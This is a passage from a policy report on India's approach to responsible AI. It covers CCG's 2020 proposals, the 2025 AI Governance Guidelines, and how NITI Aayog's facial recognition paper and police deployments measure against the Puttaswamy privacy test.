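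Industry was wary even of an advisory council. In *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020), NASSCOM, the software industry's association, asked its members to consider whether such a body was necessary at that stage and how effective it could be. NASSCOM then arranged a meeting on 9 December 2020 at which NITI Aayog presented the draft to senior industry leaders. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, took the opposite view in *Going beyond hashtags*, calling for robust regulation of the private sector and restrictions on certain uses of AI.

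NITI Aayog's own papers contain much of the case for binding duties. The enforcement draft relied on public awareness and market forces, which had led companies in other countries to regulate themselves. But Satish and Syal write that low awareness and the digital divide could make AI's harms worse in India, and people who do not know that a machine rejected them cannot pressure its maker. NITI Aayog also wrote in Part 1 that a lack of consequences reduces the incentive to act responsibly.

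Flexibility makes sense for technical standards because testing methods change quickly. It is harder to defend for duties to give reasons or hear complaints, since these duties do not depend on how the software works. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that administrative authorities must give clear and explicit reasons for their orders, and Satish and Syal expect that rule to apply when AI takes over such decisions.

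### The 2025 guidelines

The electronics ministry released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025, according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines to Promote Safe and Responsible AI* (2025). Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whom NITI Aayog had thanked in both 2021 papers, chaired the drafting committee. The committee decided that India does not need a separate AI law for now. It adapted its seven principles from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance rather than from the seven that NITI Aayog had derived from the Constitution.

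| CCG's request | In the 2025 guidelines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in fundamental rights | The Constitution is part of the existing law, but not the stated source of the principles | Binding on the state anyway; weaker in the guidelines |
| Stricter standard for government | Training for officials who buy AI | Missing |
| Overarching framework | Principles for all sectors and a coordinating group | Policy, without a statute |
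| Changes to liability law | Liability graded by function, risk and due diligence; no shift in the burden of proof | Recommended |
| Bias assessment | Audits now, common fairness standards later | Voluntary |
| Documentation of models | Transparency reports, confidential where sensitive | Voluntary |
| Human oversight | People can review or override outputs at critical points | Recommended as a requirement, especially for critical infrastructure |
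| Route for complaints | Each organisation runs its own, in several languages | Recommended as a requirement; no new independent body |

The committee wants to encourage voluntary measures with incentives such as certification and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under relaxed rules. Some measures may become compulsory as the industry matures. The committee also advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, so CCG's idea of registering sensitive systems before sale is unlikely to be adopted for now.

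The government has described the guidelines inconsistently. In December 2025 its Press Information Bureau published *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*. The title is true only in a limited sense, because any restriction has to come from existing law or from a regulator. The bureau was franker in its February 2026 summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, where it acknowledged that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable and that users often have no effective way to complain. It also listed a binding exception, the rules for online platforms. These rules, which the government amended in 2026, provide for complaints and faster removal of harmful AI-generated content, but they would not help someone whom an algorithm has refused a pension.

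The committee's plan also leaves out the Council for Ethics and Technology, which was to have had seats for civil society. The proposed AI Governance Group would consist of ministries, regulators and official advisory bodies, supported by a committee of technical, legal and security experts. The suggested membership of both bodies is only illustrative, but it includes no seat for civil society.

One new proposal, a national database of AI incidents, resembles CCG's idea of investigating AI failures like air accidents. The drafting committee recommends that organisations be able to report harm to it confidentially and without the threat of penalties. The database is meant to find patterns, so an individual would still have to complain to the organisation that caused the harm.

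CCG is not known to have commented formally on the guidelines or on their January 2025 draft. It could have made one of the more than 2,500 submissions on the draft, some of which came from academic institutions. The Centre for Internet & Society published its comments. CCG discussed the guidelines and incident databases with the electronics ministry's top civil servant in its podcast *Looking to the Future of India's Tech Policy Ecosystem*. The day after the guidelines were released, CCG launched a report on AI safety institutes for developing countries at an event described in its *Operationalising AI Safety* (2025).

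CCG's known formal submissions since then concern other subjects. *CCG NLUD's Written Submission* argued that further changes proposed in 2026 to the rules for online platforms might exceed the government's powers under the Information Technology Act. *Written Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* came closer to CCG's 2020 position. In it, a coalition that CCG leads with the Global Network Initiative asked the United Nations for AI governance based on rights and accountability.

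## Facial recognition, from 2020 to 2026

Facial recognition is the hardest case for the safeguards CCG proposed in 2020, because the police can use it on people who have not agreed to it and may never find out. NITI Aayog chose the same technology in 2022 to try out its own principles.

### Checking one face or searching through many

*Responsible AI for All* (2022), NITI Aayog's paper on facial recognition, divides the process into three stages. Software detects a face in an image, converts its distinctive features into numbers, and compares these with the numbers for faces already on file.

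Verification, or 1:1 matching, compares a face with a single record to check that people are who they claim to be. Phones do this when their owners unlock them by face. Identification, or 1:n matching, compares a face with every record in a database to find out whose it is. The police can do this after a crime, with a photograph of a suspect, or live. In Surat, they have compared live camera feeds with a watchlist since 2015.

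As NITI Aayog points out, people usually know when a machine is verifying their identity, and they face the camera in decent light. Street cameras capture people from odd angles, in shadow or behind masks, so the images are worse and errors are more frequent.

The more comparisons a program makes, the more false matches it will also produce. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. At an airport gate it makes one comparison per passenger, so an impostor would get through about once in 100,000 attempts. If the police search a million records for one unknown face, they can expect about ten false matches. If they compare a crowd of 50,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, the program makes 50 million comparisons and raises about 500 false alarms. Even if 20 people on the list are in the crowd and the program identifies them all, only 20 of the 520 alerts (about 4%)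 will be right. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms, but the police would miss more of the people they want.

### CCG's position in 2020

In the telecom submission, Kakkar and Singh said the government should consult the public before using facial recognition, or any other remote biometric identification, in public places. They said it should use such systems, "if at all", only in specific contexts and for a particular purpose, and that every use should pass the Puttaswamy test, which requires a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. They also wanted officials to consider how accurate and fair the technology currently is, and warned that tracking people in public has a chilling effect on society.

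CCG did not ask for a ban, though "if at all" leaves room for one. For the privacy concerns, Kakkar and Singh cite Amnesty International's call to ban facial recognition for mass surveillance. They also cite "The Proliferating Eyes of Argus", a post by Sangh Rakshita about state use of the technology, published on CCG's blog on 23 September 2020.

They cite *Bridges* on equality. In that case, the English Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The judges held that the force had given officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that it had failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judgment does not bind Indian courts, but it shows what a legality requirement can involve in practice.

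CCG's first two conditions are vague. Kakkar and Singh do not say who would run the consultation or whether the government could go ahead if most people objected, and they do not list any contexts in which they would accept facial recognition. A court could enforce only the third condition, the Puttaswamy test.

### The national police system

On 28 June 2019 the National Crime Records Bureau invited bids for an Automated Facial Recognition System. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India*, the bureau planned a central store of photographs in Delhi that every police station in India could search remotely. The system would collect images from other government databases, including passport records. According to the Economic Times (2020), images would also come from CCTV cameras, newspapers and police raids.

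Kakkar and Singh cite the tender as an example of the spread of AI surveillance, but do not apply the test to it. The system would probably fail the first step, legality. The home ministry traced the system's authority to a 2009 Cabinet note, the Economic Times reports. Ministers use such notes to make decisions, but Parliament does not vote on them, so they are not law. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022 later provided some of the missing legal authority. It allows the police to photograph people they arrest and the bureau to keep the records for 75 years, but does not authorise anyone to scan passers-by or search passport photographs.

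The second step requires a legitimate aim. Catching a murderer or finding a lost child clearly qualifies. But the tender also listed "modernising the police force" and "information gathering" as purposes, and these are too vague to justify searching for any particular person. They would not meet CCG's condition of a particular purpose either.

Whether the system is proportionate depends largely on which version of the test a court applies. In CCG's summary, the test requires only a rational connection between aim and means, and comparing a suspect's face with police records easily meets it. But NITI Aayog cites a stricter version, adopted by the Supreme Court in 2018, under which the state must also show that no less restrictive measure would work equally well and that the effect on the people concerned is not disproportionate. A less restrictive system might search only the records of convicted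 people, and only after a serious crime. The bureau could fairly reply that this would miss first-time offenders. A court would then have to decide whether catching them justifies including millions of passport holders in every search.

Delhi Police's existing use of facial recognition makes that harder to defend. The force had used it to pick out "habitual protestors", according to the Economic Times, and to keep people who might raise slogans or banners out of a rally the prime minister held in December 2019. Freedom of speech and assembly were therefore at stake as well as privacy.

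The last requirement, guarantees against abuse, would be hard to meet for a database open to every police station. At a minimum, someone outside the police would need to review searches, and people wrongly identified would need a way to find out and have their records corrected. The bureau could use a tender to make its contractor keep a log of searches, but not to give a court the power to order deletion.

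In November 2022 NITI Aayog still listed the national system as "yet to commence". The same list includes working state and city police systems in Tamil Nadu and Delhi from 2017 and in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Telangana from 2018.

### Digi Yatra as a test case

NITI Aayog wrote the 2022 paper with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a research group in New Delhi, and invited comments until 30 November. CCG is not known to have submitted any.

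The paper opens with a stricter rule than CCG's. People should use facial recognition voluntarily and with consent, it should never become mandatory, and greater efficiency alone should not justify it. Taken literally, this would end most police use, since people do not consent to being on a watchlist. But NITI Aayog's recommendations depart from this rule by accepting that the police may need to keep "time sensitive surveillance" secret during a security threat or a law-and-order problem. They do not specify who would decide that such a situation exists.

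NITI Aayog chose Digi Yatra, the airport boarding scheme, as its case study. Passengers enrol through an app, which creates a digital identity wallet on their phones. They send their credentials to the airport, and cameras at the checkpoints verify their faces. The airport is supposed to delete the facial data 24 hours after departure. Anyone who prefers not to enrol can show documents to a security officer.

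This was a fairly easy case because the scheme is voluntary and relies mainly on verification. NITI Aayog was also judging a project it had helped to build. In 2021, the Digi Yatra Foundation, the non-profit company that runs the scheme, asked NITI Aayog to find a start-up to develop the system, and NITI Aayog organised a competition with partners including Amazon Web Services.

NITI Aayog nevertheless found serious gaps in the scheme's policy:

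- The operator could change the deletion settings for security reasons, so the 24-hour limit was not firm.
- It could share passenger data with any security or government agency.
- The "head of the family" could consent on behalf of a spouse or other adults.
- The planned complaints system covered airlines and travel agents, but not errors by Digi Yatra itself.

The second gap matters most for surveillance, because a passenger who agrees to a face scan to board a flight has not necessarily agreed to a police search of the same data. NITI Aayog wanted any sharing of the data with police to pass the Puttaswamy test, and proposed that an ethics committee draft the rules for it. It also said the test would apply to the whole scheme if airports made it compulsory.

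### The paper's general recommendations

NITI Aayog asked for a data protection law as soon as possible that would bind state agencies, explicitly including law enforcement. It also said that every government use of facial recognition must satisfy the Puttaswamy test, including all four parts of the 2018 version of proportionality. The paper is stronger on this point than CCG's 2020 submission.

NITI Aayog was weaker on consultation. It wanted agencies to disclose their systems, publish error rates and collect feedback from the people affected, but did not ask them to consult the public before deployment. Its purchasing advice partly meets CCG's demand for a specific purpose. Under it, an agency should describe the problem it wants to solve instead of ordering a particular product, show why AI would serve the public better, and assess the risks before inviting bids. A police force that followed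 this advice would struggle to justify a purchase with a purpose as vague as "information gathering".

NITI Aayog called the ethics committees "imperative" for facial recognition, though Satish and Syal had made them optional in 2021. Each would set acceptable error rates, oversee the system and publish an annual report. The developer would have a separate committee. NITI Aayog did not give either committee the power to stop a deployment. It also suggested that an ombudsman handle complaints, as CCG had in 2020, and that the most serious cases go on to a constitutional court.

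NITI Aayog added little to what it had said about liability in 2021. Several firms may build, train and run one system, so each can blame the others, and trade secrets can prevent a victim from proving bias. NITI Aayog wanted contracts to state the vendor's responsibility for errors, and wanted those terms made public, but it did not say who should compensate a person the police arrest by mistake.

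One recommendation on bias conflicts with the concern for privacy. NITI Aayog considered access to a "pan-India database of facial information" essential for a reliable system because Indian faces vary greatly. Such a database might well reduce bias, but a government could also use it to identify strangers in a crowd.

### The versions of 2023 and 2024

The paper appeared again as Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All*, first as a white paper (2023) and then as a research paper (2024). Both carry a disclaimer that NITI Aayog paid for the study but is not responsible for its findings or opinions. A government body's discussion paper therefore became the work of an outside group, which makes it easier for a ministry to ignore.

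The text changed too. By April 2024 these differences had appeared:

| Subject | November 2022 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Pass one soon and make it bind state agencies, including the police | One sentence noting that the electronics ministry is working on a framework |
| Proportionality | Governments must meet all four parts of the 2018 version | The recommendation mentions only the original three-part test |
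| Liability | Public contracts state the vendor's responsibilities | The same, plus a call to settle who is liable for harm and how far |
| Scope of the recommendations | Government uses | Government and private uses, apart from the purchasing rules |
| Standards for Digi Yatra's software | An agency "must" take responsibility for publishing them | An agency "may" |

The first change is the most important. Parliament had passed a data protection law in August 2023, so a general call for one was out of date. But Parliament had given the police wide exemptions, so the demand that the law bind them was still relevant. The new sentence on liability is an improvement, though it calls for a rule without proposing one.

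Smaller cuts also softened the description of surveillance. The 2022 Responsible AI for All paper said that cameras can capture faces "through covert means". That phrase was gone by June 2023, and by April 2024 so was a passage that ranked several Indian cities among the most heavily watched in the world. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy added that nobody had yet assessed in depth whether Digi Yatra improved service. It still put the number of airports using the scheme at three, although more than a dozen had it by then.

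### Objections from other groups

Singh, Kansra and colleagues (2022) at Jawaharlal Nehru University replied directly to the discussion paper and welcomed NITI Aayog's request for comments on specific uses. The Internet Freedom Foundation and SFLC.in have made broader objections to facial recognition in India, and the paper answers some of them.

The foundation runs Panoptic, a website that tracks facial recognition projects. Its *Introduction to Facial Recognition Projects in India* warns that biased samples produce biased results, and criticises governments for adopting the technology before anyone had worked out solutions or standards. It notes that many civil liberties groups want a ban or a moratorium. NITI Aayog's answer on bias was to make vendors report accuracy by gender, age and type of face. It had no answer to the call for a moratorium. It wanted existing systems to comply with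 its principles but did not propose suspending them until they did.

SFLC.in's main objection in *Deployment of Facial Recognition Technology for State Surveillance and Monitoring* is that no law or authority restrains the state's use of these systems. The 2022 paper's answer was a data protection law that covered the police, but this answer had been dropped by 2024.

### The law and its exemptions in 2026

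The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people rights to correct and erase their data, and provides for a Data Protection Board to enforce them. LiveLaw's *When State Watches Protest* points out that the Act also contains broad exemptions for the state on grounds of sovereignty, security and public order. The central government can exempt an agency completely by issuing a notification. Even without one, a police force that processes data to prevent or investigate crime is exempt from most of the Act's duties, including those on notice and consent, though it must still keep the data secure.

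The Act will therefore probably protect Digi Yatra's passengers more than people on a police watchlist, although the watchlist is riskier. The government issued the Act's rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to comply with most duties, so on that timetable these will not begin until May 2027, even for passengers. According to LiveLaw, the Act remains largely unenforced because there is no working Board.

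Police use of facial recognition has moved beyond fixed cameras. At Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, the police have used a facial recognition unit reportedly called "Ikshana" and AI-enabled smart glasses from a private supplier, both connected to a camera network that feeds a central command centre. LiveLaw describes this as executive practice that no statute constrains. If that is right, the operation fails the Puttaswamy test at the same step as the 2019 tender. It is also hard to reconcile with CCG's warning about chilling effects, since the people being watched are there to protest.

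In 2021 Indian Railways tested surveillance cameras at stations in Maharashtra and Gujarat for the narrower purpose of improving women's safety, which is close to the specific context that CCG had in mind. But SFLC.in describes facial recognition cameras at railway and bus stations that connect to the National Crime Records Bureau's records. This lets the police check every traveller against a general criminal database, whatever the stated reason for installing the cameras. A traveller who objects can petition a High Court on the basis of the Puttaswamy judgment, but would first have to learn that the search had happened.
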